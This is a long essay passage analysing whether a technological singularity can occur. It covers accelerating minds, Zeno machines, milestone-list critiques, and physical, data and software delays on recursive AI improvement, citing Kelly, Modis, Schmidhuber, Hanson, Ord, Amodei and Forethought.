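Hutter called his scenarios "caricatures" because a real software society would contain minds running at different speeds. He noted that the faster a mind ran, the slower social progress would seem to it.

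In the four-year sum, suppose one group always thinks at a hundredth of the leaders' speed. Its members also have an infinite subjective future, but they see a doubling every week of their lives instead of every two years. Now suppose that the speed of another group rises only as the square root of the leaders' speed. Its members accelerate without limit too, yet their subjective years add up to

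$$2 + 1.41 + 1 + 0.71 + \cdots \approx 6.8$$

These minds experience less than seven years before reaching year 4. By the time the leaders think a million times as fast as a human, this group thinks a thousand times as fast, yet it still reaches the singularity after a finite time on its own clock. The horizon recedes only for minds that stay close enough to the leaders' speed, and those that fall too far behind are in the same position as an unaccelerated human.

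#### Machines that finish an infinite task

Outsiders who reach year 4 would find a machine that has completed infinitely many steps. The mathematician Hermann Weyl imagined such a device in the 1920s. It delivers its first result after half a minute, the second a quarter of a minute later, the third an eighth of a minute after that, and so on. Computer scientists now call it a Zeno machine, or an accelerating Turing machine, after the idealised computer that Alan Turing used to define computation.

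Svozil, in *Physics and metaphysics looks at computation*, describes it with two clocks. The machine's intrinsic time counts its cycles, and an outside observer's proper time measures how long they take. If every cycle takes a fraction $q$ of the time of the one before, starting with a cycle of length $q$, the outside total is

$$q + q^2 + q^3 + \cdots = \frac{q}{1-q}$$

while the count of cycles goes to infinity. With $q=\tfrac{1}{2}$ and four years as the unit of time, this is Yudkowsky's sum.

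Svozil found no accepted physical principle that forbids such a machine in advance. Its total energy use could in principle stay finite if each shorter cycle used proportionately less energy, but this might work only down to some limiting scale, such as the Planck scale. That limit is decisive for a machine that needs infinitely many cycles. Hutter thought modern physics raises severe barriers to such a machine.

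Even if physics allowed infinitely many steps in a finite time, the rules for the steps would not determine the state that follows them. The philosopher James Thomson illustrated this in 1954 with a lamp that is switched on or off by a button. Someone presses the button after one minute, again after another half minute, and so on, halving the interval each time. Thomson argued that the lamp cannot be on after two minutes, because each time it came on the next press turned it off, and that it cannot be off for the same kind of reason. He concluded that nobody could complete an infinite series of tasks.

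Benacerraf (1962), in *Tasks, Super-Tasks, and the Modern Eleatics*, showed that Thomson's argument is invalid. Thomson's instructions fix the state of the lamp at every moment before the two minutes are up, but not at the two-minute mark. Aladdin and Bernard could both follow them exactly, yet Aladdin could end with the lamp on and Bernard with it off. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on such "supertasks" explains the resulting difficulty, which is that the world must be in some definite state at the end, but we cannot tell which from the description of the steps.

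Growth laws also give no usable description of what follows the singularity. For $r=2$, the formula $v=1/(1-kt)$ gives a negative thinking speed immediately after the date. In one of Moravec's models, computing power grows as $\tan^2 t$, which becomes infinite at $t=\pi/2$, falls back to zero at $t=\pi$ and then rises to infinity again. He remarked that it "has lots of singularities" and that he liked the first one. Nobody would read the curve beyond that point as a forecast. Switching to the inside clock does not help, because it never reaches the singularity.

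Some infinite tasks have a natural end state, and they show that the difference between the two clocks is more than a change of units. Suppose the insiders search the decimal digits of $\pi$ for a thousand 7s in a row and agree to switch on a lamp in the outside world if they find them. If the sequence exists, they find it after a finite amount of thinking, and the lamp comes on before year 4. If it does not exist, they search forever and never learn this from the search alone. An outsider who looks at the lamp in year 4 has the answer either way, provided the lamp stays as the insiders left it.

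Copeland, in *Accelerating Turing Machines*, used questions of this kind to argue that such machines are logically possible, despite their strange powers. Copeland and Shagrir, in *Do accelerating turing machines compute the uncomputable?*, later separated an internal and an external sense in which a machine can compute an answer. They applied the distinction to the problem of deciding whether any given program will ever stop, which no ordinary computer can solve in general. An accelerating machine never computes the answer in the internal sense, but it can in the external sense, on one of two conceptions of what a Turing machine is. In the $\pi$ example, the outsider would learn something in year 4 that the insiders would never learn from the search, however long they live.

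## Why a singularity can always look near

On the inside clock, a singularity recedes only for minds that speed up. The technology writer Kevin Kelly thinks it recedes for everybody. His essay *The Singularity Is Always Near*, which he reposted after twenty years on his website, The Technium, calls a technological singularity an illusion that always seems about to happen but never does. He gives several reasons, some much better than others.

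### Steep at every point

Kelly's best argument is that exponential growth seems to be just taking off whenever you plot it. If you chart the past century of a quantity that doubles every decade, with today's value at the top, the curve is at half the chart's height ten years ago, an eighth thirty years ago and a thirty-second fifty years ago. It runs along the bottom for most of the width and shoots up at the right. Anyone who charted the previous century this way in 1800 would have got the same curve, and so will anyone who does it in 2200.

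The physicist Theodore Modis made a similar complaint about the "knee" of an exponential, the point where Kurzweil thinks growth becomes explosive. In *The Singularity Myth*, Modis (2006) drew one exponential at four vertical scales, and the apparent knee moved from time 70 to time 7. The curve grows at the same percentage rate everywhere, so it has no actual knee, and where people see one depends on what level they find impressive.

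A hyperbola also looks steep at the right-hand edge, but its growth rate keeps rising, so forecasters can calculate a date for the singularity. If they assume that growth is hyperbolic with $r=2$, the time left is one divided by the current growth rate. The table applies this rule to the exponential that doubles every decade and to the hyperbola $20/(20-t)$.

| Year of the forecast | Exponential: growth per year | Exponential: forecast date | Hyperbola: growth per year | Hyperbola: forecast date |
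|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.9% | year 14.4 | 5% | year 20 |
| 10 | 6.9% | year 24.4 | 10% | year 20 |
| 15 | 6.9% | year 29.4 | 20% | year 20 |
| 19 | 6.9% | year 33.4 | 100% | year 20 |

On the exponential curve, the singularity is always 14.4 years away, as Kelly would expect, while on the hyperbolic curve every forecaster names the same year, so the wait gets shorter. Kelly limits his argument to exponential growth, but his conclusion that the singularity is "meaningless" goes well beyond that condition.

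When growth is faster than exponential but has no singularity, the same rule still predicts one, and the predicted wait keeps shrinking even though the singularity never arrives. For example, if a quantity $A$ grows at the rate $A\log A$ and starts at $e$, the rule puts the singularity 1 unit of time ahead at the start, 0.37 units ahead after one unit, 0.14 after two and 0.05 after three.

In *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, written for Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, the computer scientist Ed Felten doubted that hyperbolic growth ever occurs. He knew of no theoretical reason to expect a literal singularity, and said that virtually nothing in nature or society grows faster than exponentially. In the comments, the AI researcher Paul Christiano objected that the population growth rate had risen from 0.001% to 1% a year.

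### Charts that point at the present

Kelly's next argument concerns the chart "Countdown to Singularity" in Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). Each point is a major event, such as the origin of life or the invention of writing. According to the book's source notes, *Chart Countdown to Singularity*, the horizontal axis shows years before the present and the vertical axis shows years to the next event. In one version both axes are logarithmic, so each tenfold step takes up the same space. The points fall close to a straight line running down to the right.

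Kelly objects that any log-log chart will show a singularity at time zero, meaning now. If Benjamin Franklin had drawn the chart in 1800, he writes, it would have pointed to 1800. (Franklin died in 1790, but someone else could have drawn it.)

The general claim is wrong. If a major event happened every hundred years, the time to the next event would always be a hundred years and the line would be flat. The line slopes down as Kurzweil's does only if the gaps between events shrink in proportion to how long ago the events happened, as with events 800, 400, 200 and 100 years ago. If this pattern continued, infinitely many events would fit before the present, so the line represents a hyperbola. Kelly takes it for an exponential, which would be straight only if the time axis were linear.

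But the choice of axes does hide the singularity's date. Suppose each gap is half of the time left before a singularity that is still 40 years away. The gap after an event 10,000 years ago is then 5,020 years instead of 5,000, a difference too small to see on the chart. The line would bend only over the last few decades, where the gaps level off towards 20 years.

Kurzweil's line stopped about thirty years before his book came out. In *The Singularity*, the blogger Kevin Drum (2005) extended it to the previous month and found that world-changing inventions should by then have been arriving about a week apart. Kurzweil replied by email that extending a log-log plot is invalid because a logarithmic time axis cannot go into the future. He said he had meant the chart only as evidence that change had accelerated in the past. He added that exponential and doubly exponential trends never reach a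 mathematical singularity, which is true, but the line on his chart follows neither kind of trend.

The Russian social scientist Andrey Korotayev noticed this. Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, took the 27 milestones behind another of Kurzweil's charts, a list that Kurzweil had borrowed from Modis. He turned each gap into a rate of milestones per year, and let the fitting procedure choose the date of the singularity instead of fixing it at the present. The best fit was

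$$y = \frac{2.054}{2029-t}$$

where $y$ is the rate and $t$ the calendar year. An exponential fitted far worse. The formula means that each gap uses up about half of the time left before 2029, so the milestones follow the same pattern as Yudkowsky's sum. A separate list by the physicist Alexander Panov, who had used none of Modis's sources, gave 2027.

If the fit is sound, Kelly's argument about exponentials does not apply to it, because a hyperbola reaches its singularity at a fixed date. The milestones may not fix that date firmly, however. Each gap implies a different date, calculated by multiplying the gap by 2.054 and adding the result to the year of the milestone.

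| Milestone on Modis's list | Year | Years to the next milestone | Date the gap implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agriculture | 9000 BC | 6,093 | 3515 |
| Wheel and writing | 2907 BC | 2,470 | 2166 |
| Greek democracy, Buddha | 437 BC | 997 | 1611 |
| Zero and decimals, fall of Rome | 560 | 901 | 2411 |
| Renaissance | 1461 | 314 | 2106 |
| Industrial revolution | 1775 | 125 | 2032 |
| Modern physics, cars, aircraft | 1900 | 50 | 2003 |
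| DNA, transistor, nuclear energy | 1950 | 45 | 2042 |

Only the last three dates fall within 30 years of 2029. The earlier milestones fit a singularity in Franklin's time about as well. For example, the gap after agriculture is 55% of that milestone's age if age is measured from 2000, and 56% if it is measured from 1800. So billions of years of history support the shape of the curve, but the singularity's date depends on a few recent events.

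### Who chooses the milestones

Most of those recent dates came from Modis himself. *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (Modis, 2002) used thirteen lists of major events, with 302 dates in all. They included a museum timeline, an encyclopaedia entry and a list by the Nobel laureate Paul Boyer, for which Modis supplied the dates. One of the thirteen was Modis's own list, which he added partly because only one of the other twelve dealt with the twentieth century.

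That one was the astronomer Carl Sagan's Cosmic Calendar, which compresses the history of the universe into a single year, using months for the early universe and seconds for recent history. Modis suspected that Sagan had gone through the calendar unit by unit, looking for an event to put in each. That method would produce accelerating milestones from almost any history.

Modis's own method carries a similar risk. He sorted the 302 dates into time bins that widen logarithmically towards the past, choosing the widths so that each bin held one cluster. He then took the peak of each cluster as a "canonical" milestone. Picking one milestone from each widening bin already brings the result close to a straight countdown line, though Modis defended the bins as a natural fit to the clusters.

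Modis criticized Kurzweil more harshly, for presenting the lists as fifteen independent sources. Modis pointed out that one list was the average of thirteen others, and that his own list and Boyer's had both drawn on the remaining twelve.

#### The historian of 1525

The AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber also built a countdown, then gave a better reason to distrust it. In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, he counted back from 2040 in lifetimes of 80 years, halving the distance each time. Modern humans began to spread from Africa 512 lifetimes before that date, agriculture began 128 lifetimes before it, and writing 64. The Renaissance and the first guns came 8 lifetimes before it, the first commercial computers one lifetime, and the personal computer and the World Wide Web half a lifetime. He allowed an error of about 10% in each date. He left the entry for a quarter of a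 lifetime, in 2020, to be filled in later.

Schmidhuber then told readers to be skeptical of the list. He was born in 1963 and hoped to see 2040, so he had a motive to find a pattern that ended there. He also imagined a historian in 1525 looking back on Western printing in about 1444, the European rediscovery of America 48 years later and the Reformation 24 years after that. If the intervals kept halving, the sequence would converge in 1540.

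He suggested that people and history books may give about the same amount of memory to each of a series of intervals that double in length going back in time. Suppose a historian keeps one event from between 500 and 1,000 years ago, one from between 250 and 500, one from between 125 and 250, and so on. Even if important events had always happened at a steady rate, the recorded ones would get closer together towards the present, following a hyperbola. The singularity would fall at about the time of writing, and a historian working a century later would find it a century later.

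This weakens Korotayev's strongest argument. He had been sceptical of such lists until he found that Modis and Panov, working separately and from different sources, had arrived at almost the same equation. But both looked back from around the year 2000, so a shared bias towards recent events would give them similar dates. A better test would compare lists drawn up in different centuries.

Schmidhuber asked whether memory explains the pattern, and in 2012 he still treated it as an open question. Change may also have really accelerated. Counts of people or transistors do not depend on what historians remember, so they are better evidence than any list of milestones.

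#### Milestones that did not arrive

Modis accepted that change had accelerated but argued that all natural growth eventually slows. In 2002 he fitted both an exponential trend and an S-shaped curve to his data. If the exponential trend continued, the next gaps between milestones would last 13.4, 6.3, 3.0 and 1.4 years, and all the remaining milestones would arrive before 2026. He called this trend exponential because he measured it per milestone, but measured against calendar time it has a finite-time singularity. The S-shaped curve matched the data somewhat better. On that curve, the pace of change had peaked around 1990 and the next gap would last 38 years.

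Twenty years later, Modis checked the forecasts. The accelerating trend had implied milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, but he found none. *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity* (Modis, 2026) does list a new milestone in 2023, which combines AI, big data and social media. Modis expects another around 2050.

If gaps of nearly thirty years between milestones are now normal, their sum is infinite and there is no finite-time singularity. But this result depends on Modis's judgement of what counts as a milestone. Someone who counted social media and AI as separate milestones would find shorter gaps and might conclude that the acceleration had continued. Modis acknowledges that the choice is subjective, and says he checked his milestones against the views of Nobel laureates and other reputable sources.

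### Change that people do not notice

Kelly considers another argument his most important, that people can't perceive a transition to a new level while they are going through it. He describes cavemen sitting around a fire when one suddenly realises that they are all talking. The others have no idea what he means. Kelly thinks the scene is absurd because language came gradually and nobody could recognise it as a breakthrough until long afterwards. He expects life over the next hundred years to feel ordinary while a change as large as language takes shape.

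This may be true of changes that people have no concept for, but it is less convincing for changes they can measure. The hyperbola in the table passes smoothly through every level, yet anyone with a calendar can record that each doubling takes less time than the last, without waiting for the new level.

*The Gentle Singularity* (Altman, June 10, 2025) describes how progress feels much as Kelly does, although Altman thinks the takeoff has already begun. In his account, people are amazed that AI can write a beautiful paragraph, but soon wonder when it will write a beautiful novel, and once it can diagnose illnesses, they ask for cures. Altman expects the experience to be "impressive but manageable", and reminds readers how unlikely the AI of 2025 would have sounded in 2020.

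He calls the curve exponential, and people who can keep up with an exponential now can keep up with it later. But he also describes AI that speeds up AI research, and robots that build the factories for more robots. Feedback like this can make growth hyperbolic, and then changes would eventually come faster than people could get used to them. If people need a year to adjust to a doubling, they start to fall behind the hyperbola in the table at year 18. Until then, life could feel as gentle as it would on an exponential.

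In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accused Altman of trying to persuade readers that everything would be fine, and said that by default it would not be. They disagree about the outcome, and a smooth curve isn't evidence for either view.

### How far ahead people can see

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge described science-fiction writers facing an opaque wall that was getting closer. They could once set their most extravagant ideas millions of years in the future, but by 1993 even an empire confined to the solar system seemed to belong to a time they could not imagine. He expected the idea of a singularity to become commonplace as the event approached, but thought the event itself might still come as a great surprise, perhaps even to the researchers who set it off.

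The limit of prediction can also move further into the future. Vinge expected computers to make people better thinkers, and better thinkers should be able to foresee more. If forecasters improve along with the technology, each generation may see past the previous generation's limit but still have a limit of its own. Vinge did not draw this conclusion himself.

How far the horizon can move depends on the growth law. Suppose forecasters can foresee three doublings. If each doubling takes ten years, they always see thirty years ahead, so the horizon moves forward by a year every year. On the hyperbola, they see as far as year 17.5 from year 0, year 18.75 from year 10 and about year 19.4 from year 15, so the horizon moves forward more and more slowly. Foreseeing ten doublings from year 0 would let them see as far as year 19.98. Better foresight brings the horizon closer to year 20, but no finite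 number of doublings reaches it.

This treats foresight as a quantity, while Vinge was thinking of quality. A person may be unable to predict what a much more intelligent mind will do next, even if nothing is accelerating.

### Which arguments bear on a fixed date

Kelly's point about exponentials is a good reply to anyone who infers a singularity from the steepness of a curve. It doesn't count against a growth law whose doubling times shrink fast enough to produce a singularity in finite time, and neither do his and Altman's observations about how change feels from within. The limit of what we can foresee could keep moving whether or not there is a fixed date for a singularity.

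Schmidhuber's doubt about memory cannot rule out a true finite-time singularity, but it makes milestone lists much weaker evidence for one. Modis's missing milestones would count directly against a predicted date if people could agree on what a milestone is. Forecasters can avoid that problem by choosing a measurable quantity, using it to estimate the singularity's date now, and estimating the date again in ten years. If the new date is ten years later, the quantity is probably growing exponentially, and if the date has not changed, Kelly's explanation does not fit.

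## Slow steps in the physical world

In the four-year sum, engineers who think a million times as fast as a human design the next computer in about a minute of calendar time and start using it at once. Real computers take longer, because somebody has to make the chips, test them and install them. The generation time, $T$, therefore has two parts:

$$T = \frac{W}{v} + P$$

$W$ is the thinking that a generation needs, in subjective years, and $v$ is the speed of the minds that do it. $P$ is the physical delay, in calendar years. It covers every step that faster thinking doesn't shorten, including any work that people still do at their own pace.

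Suppose $W$ is two years, as in Yudkowsky's argument, and $P$ is three months. The subjective length of a generation is $vT = W + vP$.

| Thinking speed | Calendar time per generation | Subjective time per generation | Share spent waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 months | 2.25 years | 11% |
| 8 | 6 months | 4 years | 50% |
| 64 | 3.4 months | 18 years | 89% |
| 1,000 | 3 months and 18 hours | 252 years | 99.2% |
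| 1,000,000 | 3 months and 1 minute | 250,002 years | 99.999% |

The generation time falls towards three months and levels off. Only finitely many generations can then occur before any given date, so by Ord's theorem there is no singularity. However fast the minds become, generations pass at most nine times as quickly as they did at human speed. Computer engineers call this kind of limit Amdahl's law. Speeding up one part of a job helps only until the other parts take up nearly all the time.

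Progress is still very fast in calendar time. If each generation doubles thinking speed, the minds reach about a million times their starting speed after nine years, compared with just under four years without the delay. From then on, their speed doubles every three months, which is a sixteenfold increase each year.

In subjective time, the same progress slows almost to a halt. In the original sum, the next doubling is always two subjective years away, and only the end of the infinite series is out of reach. With a physical delay, the next doubling also recedes, because each wait eventually lasts almost twice as long as the one before. A mind at speed 1,000,000 waits 250,000 subjective years for its next computer, about fifty times as long as people have had writing. The horizon therefore recedes in a second, stronger way, and outsiders never see the singularity either.

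If the minds switch themselves off while the factory works, each generation again takes two subjective years, but the calendar time is unchanged, so there is still no singularity.

### Light at the speed of a jetliner

In 2011 Jacob Cannell, a writer on AI, described what such waits would do to a civilisation. He imagined an electronic mind built like a brain. Neurons fire at most about a thousand times a second, so a second of human thought takes about a thousand steps. If the electronic mind took about a thousand clock cycles to do the same thinking, on a chip with a billion cycles a second it would think about a million times as fast as a person.

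At a million times human speed, light would cover only 300 metres per subjective second, roughly the speed of a jetliner. Real-time conversation would be possible only within a building. A message across the internet, which takes 200 to 300 milliseconds today, would take two or three subjective days, and the fastest network links of 2011 would seem as slow as old modems. At a billion times human speed, light would cover 30 centimetres per subjective second (Cannell mistakenly wrote 300). The core of a mind that fast would have to be no larger than a desktop computer for its parts to stay synchronized.

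Cannell thought that Moore's law would belong to these minds' distant ancestral past. Even if nanotechnology could produce a new generation of hardware in eight hours, the wait would last about 900,000 subjective years at the higher speed, roughly three times as long as our species has existed.

Cannell concluded that fast civilisations would fragment. Before the telegraph, new ideas and dialects arose locally faster than they could travel, so cultures drifted apart. The same would happen to accelerated minds, even on a single planet, and he doubted that global governments or markets could survive among the fastest of them. He also concluded that fast civilisations would turn inward. Each increase in speed makes a light-year feel longer, so sending a ship to another star would look like an increasingly poor use of resources that could go into denser and faster computers. He suggested that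 this might help explain why astronomers have found no sign of other civilisations.

His readers objected mainly to the idea of turning inward. A mind that finds a voyage tedious can slow down or sleep through it. How much a mind cares about the distant future may depend on how long it expects to live and how far ahead it can plan, and thinking faster need not change either. One reader added that a civilisation growing inward soon runs short of matter and energy, and can get more only by expanding.

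The most damaging objection was about selection. If a fast world splits into countless separate cultures, as Cannell expected, a single culture that prefers expansion will end up with most of the resources. The same reasoning applies to waiting for hardware. The loop continues as long as a few minds are willing to sleep until the next chip is ready, even if most lose interest in a chip that arrives in 250,000 years.

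Cannell conceded in the discussion that acceleration makes investment in better hardware feel just as slow as investment in space travel. This weakens his case for preferring one to the other. It also means that the inhabitants of his scenario would not experience a runaway in hardware speed.

### An economy that doubles every few weeks

Economic growth can also be explosive in calendar time but slow in subjective time. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) describes a world run by "ems", software copies of particular human brains, and estimates that its economy would double every few weeks. He bases this estimate partly on how long today's factories would take to produce their own mass in new equipment, and partly on how much faster each past economic era grew than the one before.

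The typical em runs at 1,000 times human speed. If the economy doubles every three weeks, a doubling takes 58 subjective years, and if it doubles every month, a doubling takes 83. The present world economy grows at about 3% a year and doubles in about 23 years. The ems would therefore experience growth of roughly 1% per subjective year, about a third of today's rate, while people outside would see the economy grow thousands of times larger within a year.

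Hanson calls it a myth that faster minds should make the economy grow much faster. In his account, growth speeds up mainly because factories can produce workers as quickly as machines. Today a factory can double its equipment far sooner than a country can double its trained workforce. Once workers are software, production of the hardware they run on limits how fast the economy grows, and that production depends on $P$ much more than on $v$.

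The choice of 1,000 reflects physical constraints as well as the cost of hardware. Ems at speed 1,000 have to be within about 15 kilometres of one another to meet comfortably in virtual reality, because a signal takes a tenth of a subjective second to travel that distance and back. Physical travel across a city seems very slow to them, and Hanson thinks this slowness would hugely discourage space travel, much as Cannell did. But he expects ems slower than speed 1,000 to see their jobs change before their careers end. At speed 100, for example, the economy would double every six to eight subjective years.

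Hanson expected ems to arrive while other kinds of AI were less than halfway to human ability, which looks unlikely given the AI of 2026. But the calculation applies to any workers who think a thousand times as fast as people. If their economy doubles every month, they will experience 83 years between doublings.

### When the generation time hits a floor

Ord thinks a minimum generation time is a particularly likely limit on an intelligence explosion. AI can improve itself through loops of very different lengths. Designing a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the finest chips, takes decades. Developing a better method for pretraining, the first and longest stage of training a language model, takes months. Redesigning a model's scaffold, the software that gives it tools and instructions, can take seconds.

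Ord doubts that the shortest loops offer a way around the delay, because each covers only a small part of what makes an AI system good at research. An AI agent that keeps rewriting its own scaffold while the model inside stays the same may find some improvements, but they will probably run out quickly. Continued self-improvement could shorten the longer loops a good deal, but he expects that each will still need some minimum time to produce an improvement.

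What happens at the floor depends on how much each loop adds. If every loop adds the same amount, growth becomes linear, and if every loop multiplies capability by the same factor, growth becomes exponential. Ord finds the second case quite plausible and expects it to unfold in phases:

- *Phase 0.* People do all the research, and capability grows exponentially at the familiar rate.
- *Phase 1.* AI takes over more of the work and the generation time falls. The growth rate climbs, so growth is super-exponential.
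- *Phase 2.* Research is fully automatic and the generation time has stopped falling. Growth is exponential again, with a much shorter doubling time.
- *Phase 3.* Capability nears a ceiling, and the curve bends into the top of an S.

An observer could mistake the curve for a hyperbola only during Phase 1. Even then, the curve looks less like one as the generation time approaches its floor, because the growth rate rises by less and less.

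A model without separate generations leads to the same result. Ord also writes the growth law with a delay:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = f\big(A(t-T)\big)$$

With a fixed delay $T$, the rate of improvement depends on AI's capability $A$ a time $T$ earlier. If $T$ is three months, growth over the next three months depends only on levels that AI has already reached. Those levels are finite, so $A$ is still finite at the end of the three months, and the same argument applies to each later three-month period. A fixed delay therefore rules out a singularity for any $f$, although growth can still be faster than any exponential.

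Even with a floor, the explosion can still be fast. Ord warns that a tenfold speed-up, with no change in the shape of the curve, would produce a decade of progress each year and bring many of the same dangers. The ninefold limit in the first example is nearly that large.

### Experiments, data and people

Faster hardware is only one of the things that can keep a fast mind waiting. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, considered others in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), an essay about how much good powerful AI could do. *Marginal Returns to Intelligence*, an interactive simulation based on the essay, summarises the five limits he identifies:

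- Experiments take real time.
- Some problems need data that nobody has yet.
- Some systems are intrinsically complex.
- People may resist a change, or the process may be unable to do without them.
- The laws of physics set hard limits.

The first, second and fourth of these all belong in $P$. A cell culture grows at its own pace, a telescope can't record an event before it happens, and a committee meets when its members are free. Complexity can instead make $W$ enormous. Forecasting a chaotic system such as the weather gets harder so quickly with each extra day that faster thinking extends the forecast very little. Physical law also limits how high $v$ can go.

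Amodei expects the degree to which such obstacles limit intelligence to vary by field. He rejects both the idea that intelligence can overcome all of them and the idea that they make greater intelligence almost useless. Critics of the essay have asked how anyone could be confident that the obstacles will hold, given that AI may put more thought into getting around them than civilisation has ever put into anything. That is a reasonable question about any particular obstacle, but to produce a singularity, AI would have to remove every source of delay, because any one that remained would keep the generation time above zero.

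Government is one of the slowest steps. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), Amodei compares legislators with Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to say hello. He writes that Congress can take several years to act, and that in that time AI could go from an amusing toy to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". At speed 1,000, three years of debate would last three thousand subjective years. If every generation of AI had to wait for a new law, the time needed to pass one would set the generation time. Amodei worries that the loop does not have to wait, and that society falls behind.

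That distinction also matters in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), which announces a research organisation to study what slows AI's effects. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect AI to transform society and its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think the pace of the transformation will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on those capabilities. For example, AI might discover drugs much faster while clinical trials still take years because of safety risks and regulation. An earlier paper by Narayanan and Kapoor, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), separates progress in AI methods from building applications and from their adoption, and puts the large economic and social effects decades away.

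Most of these delays come after the loop. A hospital that takes ten years to adopt a new system does not delay the laboratory working on the next one, so AI could improve explosively while hospitals changed slowly. Organisational delays set a minimum generation time only if the loop has to wait for them, as it would if each generation needed new factories, power stations and planning permission, or money from customers who had not yet learned to use the previous generation.

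Kapoor and colleagues also report a delay inside the loop. They asked frontier AI agents to do open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers firmly rejected the resulting papers. Agents do much better on tasks where success is easy to check. As long as people have to choose the questions and judge the answers, their share of the work belongs in $P$, and faster agents don't shorten it. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the test regularly with newer models, which should show whether that share is shrinking.

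### Ways to shorten the wait

**Simulation.** If a computer can predict the result of an experiment, nobody has to run the experiment. Kapoor and colleagues ask what prevents researchers from testing drugs in simulation. Chip designers already rely on simulators, as the former Intel employee Jed pointed out to Yudkowsky. In the formula, simulation moves work from $P$ to $W/v$.

It does so only if the computer that runs the simulation speeds up along with the minds. Cannell noticed that minds running on the same kind of hardware as their computers would find those computers permanently slow. At speed 1,000,000, a processor with three billion cycles a second completes only 3,000 cycles per subjective second, about the pace of the first electronic computers. In the four-year sum, faster hardware speeds up both the minds and the simulation. If better software speeds up the minds instead, a simulation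 that takes a day still takes a day.

Simulators also need checking against the physical world, especially where no earlier measurements exist. If simulation removed 90% of the three-month delay, the minimum delay would drop to nine days, and a mind at speed 1,000,000 would wait 25,000 subjective years instead of 250,000.

**Parallel trials.** Suppose the three months consist of twelve experiments that take a week each. If none depends on another, a laboratory can run all twelve at once and finish in a week. If each depends on the result of the one before, the laboratory can still finish in a week by simultaneously running every experiment that might be needed. With two possible results at each stage, that means 4,095 experiments instead of 12. Fast minds could easily plan them, but someone would have to supply the equipment. The delay would still be at least the length of one experiment.

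Adding more researchers also has limits. A speaker in an Epoch AI discussion gives the example of an assembly line, which even an unlimited number of engineers could not improve infinitely fast.

Better technology can speed up manufacturing. *The Industrial Explosion*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes three stages. AI first directs human workers, then runs factories staffed by robots, and finally uses nanotechnology to build things at very small scales. The paper tentatively estimates that, with present physical technology and plenty of AI labour, the number of robots could double in about a year, compared with six years for the most recent doubling. Eventually, the amount of physical labour might double in days or weeks.

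*The AI Industrial Explosion* also arrives at about a year, by a different method. It uses US government tables of what every industry buys from every other to calculate how fast a fully automated economy could reproduce its own equipment if it concentrated on the industries most important for doing so. The calculation assumes that technology does not improve apart from the automation, so it is a cautious estimate of what automated industry could do, though full automation is a large assumption.

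A doubling every week would be extraordinary on the outside clock. To a mind running at speed 1,000, each doubling would take 19 subjective years, about as long as today's economy takes to double. At speed 1,000,000, it would take 19,000 subjective years.

If the delay keeps shrinking, a singularity can be possible again. Suppose $P$ starts at three months and falls by 10% with every generation. The delays then add up to two and a half years, and thinking speed becomes infinite after six and a half years instead of four. But the wait for each new computer still grows in subjective time, because speed doubles with each generation while the delay falls by only a tenth. By the time the minds reach speed 1,000,000, a generation takes 11 calendar days, or about 32,000 subjective years.

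The subjective waits stop growing only if the physical delay halves every time thinking speed doubles. Factories, freight and chemical reactions would have to speed up as much as thought does, as they did in Yudkowsky's 2008 scenario, where robots gave the engineers faster hands and eyes.

### Gains from software alone

A feedback loop that improves only software does not need a factory. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes this loop from the loops of designing better chips and producing more of them. An AI system can rewrite a training method and pass it on to its successor within hours, and the successor can run on the same machines. A software-only loop is therefore the most promising way to get $P$ close to zero.

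But researchers have to find out whether a new method works, and for AI that usually means training a model. Suppose the experiments for one generation need an amount of computing $E$, and the laboratory's chips supply $C$ per year. The experiments then take at least

$$P = \frac{E}{C}$$

years, however fast the researchers think. With a fixed stock of chips, everything depends on what happens to $E$.

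If better software lets experiments run with less computing, the delay shrinks. Suppose each generation doubles the efficiency of all the software, so that the minds think twice as fast on the same chips and an experiment needs half as much computing. If the first delay is three months, the delays add up to only half a year, and the singularity arrives after four and a half years. Each generation lasts 2.25 subjective years, so in subjective time the horizon recedes as it does in the original sum.

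If researchers instead have to test each idea on a model about as large as the best one their chips can train, better software lets them train a more capable model with the same amount of computing, but each test still occupies the chips for three months. $E$ and the floor therefore stay the same.

The disagreement about computing power is therefore largely about whether small experiments can replace large ones. When a method that works on a small model reliably works on a large one, researchers can test it on the small one, and computing power is a weak constraint. But some methods show their value or their faults only at full scale. Extra thinking can help by identifying the few experiments most worth running, which lowers $E$. But the thinking also uses chips, so a laboratory that runs its artificial researchers faster has less computing power left for their experiments.

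Ord describes a favourable case for self-improving software, set out by Eth and Davidson in 2025, in which each AI system makes its successor quicker to train as well as quicker to run. If such improvements could continue forever at a sufficient rate, the generation time would shrink fast enough for a singularity. Eth and Davidson don't suggest that they could, and Ord expects training time to reach a limit that no further improvement can lower. The length of that minimum training time matters a good deal in practice. If it were one day, there could be 365 generations a year, and if each improved the software by just 2%, the software would be over a thousand times better by the end of the year.

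Data may be another bottleneck. Present AI systems need a great many examples to learn from, so automating most jobs might require millions of recordings of people doing each of them, which could take years or decades to collect. Forethought examined this and other data bottlenecks and doubted that they would stop an intelligence explosion from accelerating. Software that learned from as few examples as a person does would remove much of the problem, but not the wait for results that nobody has yet, such as how a bridge holds up over thirty winters.

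## Whether intelligence can grow without limit

Even a loop without delays produces a singularity only if some quantity in it keeps growing. In the models so far, that quantity is thinking speed, computing power, knowledge or just $A$, the level of AI, and these may have different limits. A machine that could do infinitely many sums in a second would be infinitely fast, but it isn't clear whether it would be infinitely intelligent, or what infinite intelligence would mean.

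### Speed without intelligence

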